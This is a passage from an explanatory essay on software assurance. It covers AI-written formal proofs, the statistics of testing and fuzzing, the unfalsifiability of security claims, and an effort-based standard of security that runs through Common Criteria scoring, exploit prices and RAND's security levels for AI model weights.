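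Much of the difficulty comes from glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. Anthropic and Theorem used a smaller library, musl, on RISC-V. Before a simple program's own code begins, glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl does on RISC-V. One routine that glibc calls during start-up compares two strings of text. The musl version has 14 instructions, including four jumps, while the glibc version used on Zellic's processor has 316, including 45 jumps, because its programmers optimised it for speed.

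Zellic's theorem has many conditions. It assumes that the program runs on the exact processor in the team's development machine, that the kernel never refuses certain requests for memory, and that no other program interferes. It allows the program to crash during start-up, but every run that gets past start-up must end as specified. The result is therefore a demonstration that such proofs are possible on x86, and most of its value is in the model of the processor, which other proofs can reuse.

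### Longer proofs and less labour

The AI-written proofs are longer for their size of program than the ones that people wrote by hand:

| | Code verified | Lines of proof | Ratio | Who wrote the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | 165,000 | 19 per line of C | Experts, in about 20 person-years |
| CompCert | 6,000 lines of compiler | 32,000 | 5 per line | Experts |
| Typical program from Anthropic and Theorem | 18,000 machine instructions | 600,000 | 33 per instruction | Claude |

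One line of C usually becomes several machine instructions, so the gap between seL4 and the programs from OSS-Fuzz is wider than the ratios suggest. seL4's proofs also show that the kernel behaves exactly as specified, whereas most of Claude's show only that a program doesn't crash. Proofs about machine code need more steps than proofs about C, and there is little reason to keep proofs short when a model can write a million lines a day.

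*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the project produced 180 million lines of proof. The seL4 team wrote about 8,000 lines of proof per person-year, so the same output would have taken them around 22,000 person-years. People would have found shorter proofs, but even a tenth of that labour would have been infeasible for 123 libraries whose developers mostly give them away.

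Some human labour remains. Anthropic's announcement alone has fifteen authors, and Zellic describes its method as combining AI models with expert guidance. But much of this labour goes into things that many proofs share, such as the model of a processor, whereas experts spent most of seL4's twenty person-years on one kernel and on tools for verifying it.

Nearly everyone who has reported these results has a stake in them. Anthropic and Google sell the models that wrote the proofs, Theorem works on verification commercially, and Zellic sells security reviews. Lim and colleagues are more critical, but their group has worked on fuzzing for a decade and they are promoting their own kind of harness. None of them can fake a proof that other people can run through a checker. But a company can choose which programs to attempt, which property to prove and which costs to publish, so the theorems deserve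 more confidence than any general claim about how cheap verification has become.

### What is still out of reach

The models used by Zellic and Anthropic don't cover programs with several threads, which run at the same time and share memory. Two threads that each take 100 steps can interleave in about 9 × 10^58 different orders, and a bug may appear in only a few of them. A proof needs an invariant that holds whichever thread runs next, though it doesn't have to list the orders. Most large programs, including web browsers and servers, use threads. They also load shared libraries while running, which these models leave out too.

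Better models of the machine would not help prove properties that nobody has written down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) discusses logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules of how it should work. For example, a shop's website might accept the same discount code twice. Such bugs rarely cause a crash or any other failure that automated tools detect, so a proof that the website never crashes does not rule them out.

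Somebody therefore has to state the rules, which can take many decisions. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, give the example of a queue that several threads use at once. Before the proof begins, the designer must decide whether items must come out in the order they went in, which operations happen in a single step, and whether a request for memory can fail. AI can propose answers, but it often gets the meaning wrong. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of the translated statements as well formed, but only 60.5% meant the same as the original.

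The largest programs combine these difficulties. CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, has hundreds of thousands of lines of C and no precise definition of what it should do. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents rewrite its functions in Lean, test each Lean version against the real program on at least 50,000 inputs, and then prove a property of it. By November the agents had written 613,318 lines and covered 16% of CPython. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

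The agents proved theorems more easily than they chose useful ones. On the first attempt they proved at least one theorem about every function, and all the proofs were correct, but a review found that fewer than half of the functions checked had a useful theorem. For a function that counts the numbers in a range, one theorem was that any answer it returns is at least zero, which would be true even if the function always crashed. Andrews and Zhang then had a second agent check whether a broken version of the function could also satisfy each theorem.

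With that rule in place, the agents needed up to nine rounds of review for a single file. The number of accepted functions sometimes fell between rounds because a reviewer had found that a valid proof was wrong about the real Python, and every result that relied on it had to be discarded.

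## What a failed search for flaws shows

Most software has not been proved safe. Its developers can point only to testing and review that found no serious flaws, or only flaws they have since fixed. Even a verified system relies on this kind of evidence for the parts of its trusted base that nobody can prove correct, such as the processor. The evidence is much stronger for safety against accidents than for safety against attackers.

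### One failure in a billion hours

Suppose that every trial of a system has the same unknown probability *p* of failing, and that *n* trials in a row succeed. The chance of this is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about e^(−*np*), which drops below 5% once *np* exceeds 3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After 300 operations without one, the true rate could still be 1%.

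Safety requirements for aircraft are much stricter. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even a system that only just met this limit would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But by the rule above, showing that a system meets the limit takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

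In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, they would wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure.

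Butler and Finelli also examined the usual ways around this problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, each bug appeared about a quarter as often as the one before. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug would appear only once in 10^14 inputs. At ten inputs a second, finding it would take hundreds of thousands of years.

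Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide each output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for everybody. To measure how often versions fail together, testers must again wait for an extremely rare event.

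Faster testing helps some systems. If a system handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's requirement needs only 1.3 years of testing. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs every second, so it gains nothing. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computers have made much longer tests feasible. Testers are then often limited by whether they can trust the test equipment, including the part that decides whether an output is correct.

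They had also argued that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for *t* hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another *t*. Anyone who concludes after 1,000 hours of testing that a program will probably run for a million must more or less have believed it already. A proof could justify such a belief, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Counts like the one by Fonseca and colleagues, who found 16 bugs in three verified systems, have begun to fill that gap.

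### An attacker chooses the input

These calculations all assume that the future will resemble the tests. A program's failure rate depends on its users as well as its code. Let *Q*(*x*) be the probability that ordinary use produces the input *x*, and let *B* be the set of inputs that trigger a flaw. The failure rate is then

*p* = Σ *Q*(*x*), summed over every *x* in *B*.

Testing with ordinary inputs can show that this sum is small. But an attacker ignores *Q* and looks for a single member of *B*. An attacker who finds one can send it every time, which makes *p* equal to 1.

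The buffer routine with the wraparound flaw is an extreme case. A year of testing at a billion random requests a second would very probably find nothing, and the testers could correctly report a failure rate below one in 10^16, even though a programmer who reads the check can break the routine with one request.

Real systems contain many faults that almost never appear in normal use. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A manufacturer who cares only about reliability can leave such faults alone. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure measured in one environment into one for another, and an attacker deliberately creates a new environment.

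Testers can search for flaws the way an attacker would. How much a failed search shows depends on how likely it was to find a flaw if one existed. Suppose a program has a 50% chance of containing a certain kind of flaw. If a search that would catch the flaw nine times out of ten finds nothing, the probability that the flaw exists falls to 9%. If the search would catch it only one time in ten, the probability falls only to 47%.

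The best evidence of how well a search finds flaws is its record on other programs. The researchers who found the bugs in CompCert's unverified front end used Csmith, a tool that tests C compilers with randomly generated programs, and reported 325 bugs in various compilers. According to *The HACMS program*, they then spent about six CPU-years trying to make CompCert produce wrong code and failed, although they had succeeded with every other compiler they tested. Their failure is informative because the same search kept finding bugs in similar programs. Böck's failure to find bugs in the newest OpenSSL code also carries some weight, because his set-up had found Heartbleed in six hours. But Donaldson points out that the number of bugs a fuzzer finds depends partly on how much the program has already been fuzzed. If all the bugs a new fuzzer can reach were found and fixed after earlier fuzzing,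 it will find nothing, however many other bugs remain.

### What observation can refute

Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a successful attack shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because one that has survived so far may be broken tomorrow. A claim that a system is insecure can therefore never be proved wrong.

Observation can refute a claim that a security measure is *sufficient*, but not a claim that it is *necessary*. For example, a single successful guess would refute the claim that long random passwords stop guessing attacks. If a measure is necessary, every system without it is insecure. Refuting that would require finding a secure system that lacks the measure, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a large online shop for fifteen years without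 incident, but this does not refute the claim that a stronger password is necessary.

As a result, experience can justify adding precautions to the list but never removing them. Herley gives the example of advice to use a different strong password for every account. Following this advice for 100 accounts means memorising as much random information as the first 1,362 digits of π.

A commenter on Schneier's blog post about Herley's article, *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), objected that security is a matter of degree, and that one has to ask "insecure to whom, your neighbor or the NSA?" Herley's article already addresses the point about degree. If people who change their passwords regularly fare no better than people who don't, a defender of the advice can reply that the benefit appears only when another defence fails, just as lifeboats make no difference until the ship sinks.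 The claim that the advice improves security becomes testable only if its defenders specify in advance when the difference should appear.

Proofs have this difficulty too. A cryptographer who assumes that attackers *cannot* solve some problem will learn otherwise if they do. But no observation can refute the assumption that attackers *can* do something, such as steal a file of passwords, because they may not have done it yet. Herley does not consider this a defect of proofs, which usually aim to show that a design is sufficient, not that it is the only sufficient one.

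A later survey by Herley and van Oorschot, *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, treats the gap between proofs and real systems as impossible to close. Böhme disagrees, arguing that each successful attack lets people improve the model and so narrow the gap. This is a good answer for claims that defences are sufficient, which attacks can refute, but not for claims that a defence is necessary, because studying successful attacks never reveals that a defence was unnecessary.

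The commenter's second point, about who the attacker is, suggests a better way to deal with Herley's asymmetry, which applies to predictions without a deadline. "Somebody will break this system," for example, can never be proved wrong. The effort standard requires claims with limits, such as "this team, with a million dollars, will break it within a month." A month without success would refute that prediction, but extending the result to every team with the same budget still takes an argument.

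### Estimating what the next test will find

Richard Hamlet and Ross Taylor argued that if a fuzzer finds no vulnerability, even after a year, the tester cannot claim *any* degree of confidence that none exists. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) responds with statistics from ecology. An ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest can use the number of species caught only once to estimate how many remain uncaught. In testing, each input corresponds to an insect and each program behaviour to a species.

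The basic tool is the Good–Turing estimate. If *f*₁ behaviours have each appeared exactly once in *n* tests, the probability that the next test shows a new behaviour is about *f*₁/*n*.

Suppose that a fuzzer gives a program a million images and records the path that each one takes through the code. The images take 500 different paths, most of them thousands of times, but 20 paths occur only once. The estimated probability that the next image takes a new path is 20 in a million, or about one in 50,000. If we set aside one of the million images at random, the probability that no other image took its path is 20 in a million, because only 20 paths occurred once. The next image is compared with a million others instead of 999,999, so its chance of taking a new path is almost the same.

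If every undiscovered vulnerability would show up as a new behaviour, the estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a vulnerability. Böhme uses it this way to measure residual risk, the chance that flaws remain. If none of the million images caused a crash, the rule of three gives a tighter limit for crashes, three in a million, but the Good–Turing estimate also shows whether the fuzzer is still reaching new parts of the program. Even a small estimate can leave plenty to discover. At a thousand inputs a second, an estimate of one in a million would still mean a new path about every seventeen minutes. A tester can also extrapolate, for example to predict how much more fuzzing would bring the estimate down to 10⁻⁸.

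The estimate assumes that every test comes from the same source in the same way. The fuzzer AFL breaks this assumption because it builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code. In experiments on six programs, totalling 8.2 months of fuzzing, Böhme found that the resulting error shrank as the number of tests grew. The simplest version also assumes that each input triggers exactly one behaviour. Every version ignores flaws that the testing tool cannot detect, such as a leaked password when the fuzzer checks only for crashes.

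For security, the most important assumption is about the attacker. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), the estimate covers an attacker who has no more resources and no better fuzzer than the tester. If the flawed buffer routine were given a billion random requests, it would almost certainly reject them all. No behaviour would have occurred exactly once, so the estimate would be zero. That would be almost exactly right for the next random request, but useless for judging the risk from an attacker who can read the code.

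### The exponential cost of fuzzing

An attacker might simply buy more computers than the defender. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how much this helps, using more than four CPU-years of fuzzing:

| Programs | Fuzzer | Length of each run | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 263 from OSS-Fuzz | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 4 |
| 25 with known vulnerabilities | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 20 |
| 6 other open-source programs | AFL | 96 hours (90 days for one program) | 10 |

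The study simulated extra machines by rescaling time, so one machine running for six hours counted as eight machines running for 45 minutes. This assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly, so real machines would do somewhat worse.

Each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of new vulnerabilities, so the number of machines needed grew exponentially with each further vulnerability. This pattern accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the 25 programs with known vulnerabilities. Finding the *same* vulnerabilities sooner was much easier, since 512 machines took less than a minute to find what one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes.

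A simple model explains both results. If the fuzzer has probability *pᵢ* of triggering bug *i* with each input, the expected number of bugs it finds in *n* inputs is

*S*(*n*) = Σ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)^*n*].

Each bug is very unlikely to appear until *n* approaches 1/*pᵢ*, and almost certain to have appeared soon afterwards. If the bugs have probabilities of one in 1,000, one in 2,000, one in 4,000 and so on, each doubling of *n* makes roughly one more bug likely to appear. The law depends on the bugs differing in rarity in this way. If all the bugs were equally rare, or if only one were left, adding machines would produce results much faster.

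Böhme and Falk imagine a case in which Google finds nothing new in a month on 25,000 machines, then rents 2.5 million, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker would need 250 million machines to find five more in a month with the same fuzzer, which is reassuring. But their estimate that an attacker with five million machines, twice Google's number, has about a 15% chance or less of finding one looks too low. Five bugs for a hundredfold increase in machines is about 0.75 bugs per doubling, so the chance is closer to even. A defender who wants to be safe from an attacker with somewhat more machines has to keep fuzzing well past the point where bugs become rare.

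The experiments also provide more evidence about the early stages of fuzzing than the late ones. Böhme and Falk left out programs on which the fuzzer stopped making progress within minutes, and removed the sample inputs that normally give it a head start. Late stages can be hard to predict. On libxml2, a library for reading XML files, AFL's coverage of the code began to grow faster after a slow period. When they extended the run to three months, they found two separate phases of growth, and an estimate made during the first would have missed the second.

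Later work on fuzzing mostly fits the pattern. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment in which coverage grew roughly with the logarithm of time. Better planning reduces the effort required but doesn't change the shape of the curve. In simulations for *Raise or Check?* (2026), a study of how to predict where extra fuzzing would be useful, the most efficient strategy used about 92 fuzzing sessions for each vulnerability found, while several others used nearly 180. By Böhme and Falk's law, halving the effort has the same effect as doubling the number of machines, which adds one more fixed increment of discoveries.

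### A different kind of search

When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners about their results, several recommended improving the fuzzer rather than adding machines. Cornelius Aschermann, a fuzzing researcher, pointed out that how hard a bug is to find isn't fixed. A fuzzer that uses the grammar of a file format can reach code with a fraction of the computing needed by one that doesn't. In the model, a better method changes the probabilities *pᵢ*, so a probability of one in a trillion may rise to one in a thousand.

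People seem to run out of bugs more slowly than fuzzers do. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the rate of discovery as a power law, falling in proportion to 1/*t*^α with time *t*. In experiments, α was between 2 and 4 for simple fuzzers but only about 0.4 for people in a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. After ten times as long, the rate falls to 1% of what it was if α = 2, but only to 40% if α = 0.4. At α = 0.4, doubling the time also raises the total number of discoveries by about half. The exponential growth in effort that Böhme and Falk measured therefore applies to repeating one method, whereas a crowd uses many. Some of the difference may have other causes, such as new code for the crowd to examine, and even a crowd must slow down eventually if the number of bugs is finite.

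Switching from fuzzers to AI agents that read source code is another change of method. In 2026, agents used by Anthropic and Theorem found hundreds of bugs in libraries that fuzzers had already tested. A Good–Turing estimate from those earlier tests would have covered only what the same fuzzers were likely to find next.

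## The effort standard: security measured by the cost of finding a flaw

Under the effort standard, a system is secure enough for a stated threat model if the expected cost of finding and using a flaw exceeds what the attacker can or would spend. A search that finds no flaws gives some idea of what an attacker would have to spend to find one, although it cannot show that the system has none.

The cost of finding a flaw includes skilled labour, computing time, equipment, bribes and the risk of prison. Attackers are limited by their resources, and how much of those resources they would spend depends on the prize. A gang with ten million dollars will not normally spend it all to steal one million.

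An average can hide an easy way in. Suppose that one attacker in ten happens on a method that costs $1,000, while the other nine would need $100 million. The expected cost is about $90 million, so the system looks safe from anyone with $10 million, yet each such attacker has a 10% chance of success. A stricter version of the standard avoids this. Let *C* be the cost of breaking the system by the best strategy available to the attacker, and *B* the most that the attacker can or would spend. The system is secure enough if

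P(*C* ≤ *B*) ≤ ε,

where ε is the risk that its owner is prepared to accept. Concrete security in cryptography has the same form, with computing time in place of money.

### How much effort is superhuman

People use "superhuman effort" for very different amounts of work:

1. **More than one expert can do.** A career of 40 years at 2,000 hours a year comes to 80,000 hours.
2. **More than any human organisation can do.** A thousand specialists working for five years supply about 10 million hours, and few organisations could assemble such a team for one target.
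3. **More than any physically possible attacker can do.** This limit comes from physics, so no amount of hiring changes it.

The energy needed to guess a long encryption key is an example of a physical limit. Erasing one bit of information at the temperature of deep space takes at least 3 × 10^−23 joules, so the sun's entire output for a year could power about 2^188 erasures. A conventional computer that erased only one bit per key would need the sun's output for about 3 × 10^20 years to try every 256-bit key. This limit applies to guessing on a conventional computer, whereas a quantum computer would need only about 2^128 steps.

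The laws of physics do not protect a flawed program in this way. The request that breaks the flawed buffer routine is just two numbers, which anybody can type in a few seconds. All the difficulty is in finding them. From here on, "superhuman effort" therefore means more skilled work than any human attacker or organisation in the threat model could supply.

### From work factor to effort

Shannon measured ciphers by the work needed to break them. In 1975, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder considered whether the same idea could guide the design of whole computer systems. They called the effort needed to get around a protection mechanism its work factor, and advised designers to compare it with the attacker's resources.

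Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26^4 = 456,976 possible values. An attacker who has to type each guess at a terminal, one every five seconds, needs about 26 days to try them all. A computer that makes a million guesses a second needs less than half a second. The work factor therefore depends on the attacker as well as the password.

Saltzer and Schroeder listed the work factor separately from their eight main design principles because it applied "only imperfectly to computer systems". An attacker cannot defeat a well-designed access check by trying possibilities one after another, and has to wait for a hardware failure or look for a mistake in the implementation. Saltzer and Schroeder thought it very difficult to estimate how long either would take.

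Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues tried to make the estimate possible by borrowing from reliability theory in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993). Reliability engineers study how long a system runs before it fails. For deliberate attacks, Littlewood and colleagues replaced time with effort, because a system that nobody attacks can stay unbreached indefinitely, however many flaws it has. Effort also suits attacks in which duration hardly matters. Whether a bribe works depends on its size, and somebody who hides a malicious function in a product during development does nearly all the work before the product exists.

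If *E* is the effort that attackers expend before the next breach, the security function is

*R*(*e*) = P(*E* > *e*),

the probability that the system survives an effort of *e*. The strict form of the effort standard then requires *R*(*B*) to be at least 1 − ε. Another useful quantity is the hazard rate *h*(*e*), the chance of a breach per unit of further effort when the first *e* units have failed.

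The simplest case is a constant hazard rate λ. The effort to a breach then follows an exponential distribution, with *R*(*e*) = e^(−λ*e*) and mean 1/λ. An attacker who has failed for a month faces the same expected remaining effort as on the first day. If the prize is worth *V*, each further unit of effort costs 1 and brings in λ*V* on average, so in this special case an attack is worthwhile to a rational attacker exactly when *V* exceeds the mean cost, 1/λ.

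Littlewood and colleagues had reasons to doubt that the hazard rate is constant. Attackers presumably try their most promising ideas first, which makes the rate fall as they continue. But they also learn about the system, which makes it rise. For example, someone who guesses four-letter passwords without repeating any begins with a chance of one in 456,976 and is certain to succeed on the last guess. These tendencies may or may not cancel out. *R*(*e*) might also level off above zero, in which case even unlimited effort could fail.

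A more serious difficulty is that reliability engineers can in principle list every input a program might receive, but an attacker's job is sometimes "to invent that which has not been thought of". An attack that no one could conceive of at the start can become likely after enough study. Littlewood and colleagues called their proposal tentative and suggested testing it by inviting "tame" attackers to break into a real system.

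### Students as attackers

*Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot experiment run by some of the same researchers. The target was a set of 22 Sun workstations with a shared file server at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Other people were using the machines normally, and the experimenters planted no flaws. They planned for 10 to 15 attackers, who were final-year computer engineering students with ordinary accounts. One aim was to find out whether time, skill, money and other resources could be combined into a single measure of effort.

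*A Taxonomy and Overview of Information Security Experiments* (Jonsson and Janczewski, 1997) describes later, larger experiments in which undergraduates with no special knowledge of security had about four weeks to break into a system as many times as possible. Each was expected to work 40 to 80 hours. They reported every successful intrusion and the effort it had taken, while a supervisor made sure they did nothing illegal and did not disturb other users. Some wrote their own tools, and others used tools they found.

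From data of this kind, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, proposed that an attack has three phases:

1. **Learning.** The attacker is still finding out how the system works and seldom succeeds. An earlier version, Jonsson and Olovsson (1996), in *An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process*, attributes any breach in this phase to luck.
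2. **Standard attacks.** The attacker tries known methods, and breaches are much more frequent.
3. **Innovative attacks.** The known methods have run out, the attacker has to invent new ones, and breaches become rare again.

In the standard phase, the times between breaches seemed to follow an exponential distribution, as they would if the hazard rate were constant. *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2005) takes the experiments to show that a team of two amateurs needs about four hours per breach. At that rate, a system would have a 5% chance of surviving twelve hours of attack.

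The experiments showed that effort can be measured, but the good fit was for the phase of standard attacks, which a careful owner has already blocked. A system claimed to withstand superhuman effort has to survive the innovative phase, for which there is little data because the students produced few breaches.

The exponential distribution also fits the times between real intrusions less well than a log-normal distribution, which allows for more very short and very long gaps. *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (Holm, 2014) found this by examining every intrusion detected on more than 260,000 computers in almost three years. The records give calendar time, though, and nobody knows how much effort the intruders spent.

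McQueen and colleagues, who work on industrial control systems, also estimated how long an attacker needs to break into a component with no known flaws. They assumed that a component yields a new vulnerability every 30.4 days on average, that an expert can exploit all of them and a novice 15%, and that a working exploit takes 5.8 days to appear. Under these assumptions, an expert needs 21 days on average and a novice about 193.

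In a case study by McQueen and colleagues, engineers had removed 86% of the known vulnerabilities from a control system. But the easiest route in went through a component that had lost only 42% of its vulnerabilities, and the time needed to break into that component had risen by just 13% to 30%. Counting fixed flaws can therefore greatly overstate the extra effort an attacker faces. The figures rest on assumptions that McQueen and colleagues admit they had not validated. They call one of these, the eight hours allowed for an attack with a ready-made exploit, somewhat arbitrary.

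Such assumptions were common. *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009) surveyed attempts to measure security between 1981 and 2008 and found the validity of most methods "strikingly unclear".

### Scoring an attack under the Common Criteria

Governments needed a practical measure of security before researchers had a reliable one. The Common Criteria is an international standard that licensed laboratories use to evaluate security products, and about thirty countries recognise the certificates. Evaluators rate each attack they can think of by its "attack potential", the sum of points for five factors.

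Suppose a payment terminal contains the buffer routine with the wraparound flaw. An expert obtains design documents that the manufacturer shares only under a confidentiality agreement, has a terminal to experiment on for ten days, buys a specialised protocol analyser, and breaks in after 25 days in total. The middle column gives the score for this attack under version 3.1 of the evaluation manual. The right-hand column gives the score for the same attack after somebody has published a script that carries it out.

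| Factor (range of points) | The expert's attack | With a published script |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time (0 to 19) | Up to one month: 4 | Up to one day: 0 |
| Expertise (0 to 8) | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the product (0 to 11) | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity (0 to 10) | Moderate: 4 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment (0 to 9) | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| **Total** | **21** | **1** |

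An attack that totals up to 9 points can succeed with "basic" potential. A total of 10 to 13 requires "enhanced-basic" potential, 14 to 19 "moderate", 20 to 24 "high", and anything above that "beyond high". At 21 points, the terminal resists attackers with moderate potential but not those with high potential, provided that the evaluators have not missed an easier attack. Once the script is public, even attackers with basic potential can succeed.

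The points are a convention, and no experiment supports counting an expert's skill as equal to six weeks of work. The scale also gives the same 19 points to any attack that takes more than six months, however long. One expert (6 points) who works that long with free access to the product, public documents and an ordinary computer scores 25, which is already beyond high. A product can therefore hold the best rating for resistance to attack even though a single expert could break it in seven months, which is far less effort than a large organisation could make.

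Evaluators combine these scores with requirements on how the developers worked, and grade the result from evaluation assurance level 1 (EAL1) to EAL7. The two highest levels require resistance to attackers with high potential and a formal model of the product's security policy, with a proof that the policy's rules are consistent with its goals. EAL7 also requires a formal specification of the product's interfaces and a formal high-level design, and the developers must prove that the two agree. It doesn't require a proof about the code, so the proofs for seL4 go further than the highest official level.

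The scheme's designers evidently regarded proof and effort as complementary. A laboratory can spend only a few months attacking a product, and a formal model provides some evidence about attacks the laboratory had no time to try.

### What a break costs on the market

In 2002 Stuart Schechter, then at Harvard, proposed measuring a system's strength in money, which provides a unit that points lack. His measure, the cost to break, is the least anybody would have to spend to find a new vulnerability and exploit it. To estimate it, he proposed offering a reward for a new vulnerability and raising the offer until somebody claims it. The reward is a rough lower bound on the cost while it remains unclaimed, and an upper bound once somebody claims it.

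The lower bound is the weaker of the two, because people may ignore a $10,000 reward for reasons other than the cost of finding a flaw. They may not have heard of it, may doubt that the company will pay, or may have been offered $100,000 by a criminal. The upper bound is more reliable because an attacker with enough money can buy a flaw that somebody else has found.

Brokers publish what they will pay for such findings, and their offers for phones have risen steeply. In 2019 Zerodium offered $2 million for a way to take over an iPhone without any action by its owner. In April 2024 Crowdfense offered between $5 million and $7 million for iPhone exploits. In August 2025 Advanced Security Solutions, a new company in the United Arab Emirates, advertised up to $20 million for a tool that could break into any smartphone with a text message. Apple's top reward rose to $2 million in October 2025,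 or more than $5 million with bonuses.

These are offers to buy, and the brokers do not publish what they pay. A price also reflects what the buyer hopes to gain, so an exploit that sells for $5 million may have cost its discoverer a tenth of that. Even so, the rise suggests that phones have become much harder to break, because buyers would not keep raising their offers if plenty of sellers accepted the old price. Almost no individual could afford $20 million to break into a phone, but a government easily could.

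### RAND's levels for AI model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that it learned in training, and whoever copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND, applies the effort standard to the companies that store them. It defines five security levels by the attackers whose attempts a company could probably defeat:

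| Level | Attackers | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in routine operations | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable state agencies, in top-priority operations | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

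The figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. They specify what the attacker *can* spend and leave out motive, which is sensible when nobody knows what a stolen model would be worth. SL5 corresponds closely to superhuman effort, and Nevo and colleagues judged that reaching it would take any company years of work and help from national security agencies. Since 2025, the SL5 Task Force has been trying to define concrete requirements for that level.

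A company can't measure its level directly, because it can't hire a thousand state hackers to test its defences. Nevo and colleagues instead catalogued 38 ways of stealing weights, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware, and asked experts which defences each class of attacker could overcome. The levels are therefore an informed judgement about the effort an attack would take, and they don't account for attacks missing from the catalogue.

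### Hard cases

A flaw can go unnoticed even when it takes little effort to find. Groth16, a common kind of zero-knowledge proof, is secure only if the developers complete a set-up procedure before launch. *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* (Chaliasos, 2026) describes two live systems whose developers had not completed it correctly. Friendly hackers used the flaw to rescue about $1.5 million from one system, and a thief emptied the other. These were the first known attacks on live systems of this type, and they required no new cryptography. Chaliasos, whose firm audits such systems, says that a very simple prompt to an AI model reveals the flaw immediately. Auditors had usually treated the set-up as outside their task.

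These systems did not meet the effort standard even before anyone looked for flaws, because *C* is the cost of the attacker's best available strategy, and that cost was low from the day they went live. They had survived because few people understood the code and easier targets held more money, which Chaliasos calls "accidental shelter". An owner who infers a high *C* from a history without attacks is mistaking attackers' lack of interest for a high cost of attack.

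**One discovery, a million targets.** Suppose that a flaw in a home router costs $5 million to find, that using it costs $1 per router, and that each household's data are worth $20 to a thief. No household is worth a $5 million attack. But a thief who attacks a million of them gains $19 million after the cost of using the flaw, for an outlay of $5 million. In general the attack pays if

*N*(*v* − *c*) > *F*,

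where *F* is the cost of finding the flaw, *c* the cost of using it once, *v* the value of each target and *N* the number of targets. The comparison therefore has to be with everything that the flaw exposes, and the manufacturer is better placed to make it than any customer. Littlewood and colleagues noticed the same effect in their model, where one vulnerability can produce a whole cluster of breaches after the first. Evaluators of smart cards score the finding of an attack separately from its repetition for this reason.

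Owners can also reduce *N*. If the manufacturer can repair most routers within a day of the first theft, the thief may reach only 100,000 of them. The gain is then $1.9 million, and the attack is no longer profitable.

The strict form of the standard accounts for lucky attackers through ε, the chance that an attacker succeeds within the budget. But an ε that is acceptable for one attacker may be too high for many. If each of a thousand attackers independently has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%.

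Littlewood and colleagues show that, with a constant hazard rate, a thousand small efforts threaten the owner exactly as much as one large effort of the same total size. They doubt that this holds in practice. Attackers who all try the same standard methods repeat one another's failures and add little to the threat, while attackers who divide the work among themselves could do better than independent ones. An owner who doesn't know which kind to expect should take *B* as the total that all attackers together might spend.

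Cost deters attackers only if an attack costs more than the prize is worth. If breaking the system would give an attacker control of a country's weapons, or billions of dollars in untraceable money, the owner can't rely on attackers to lose interest, so *B* has to be everything they are able to spend. That standard is still usable, and RAND's levels are based on it.

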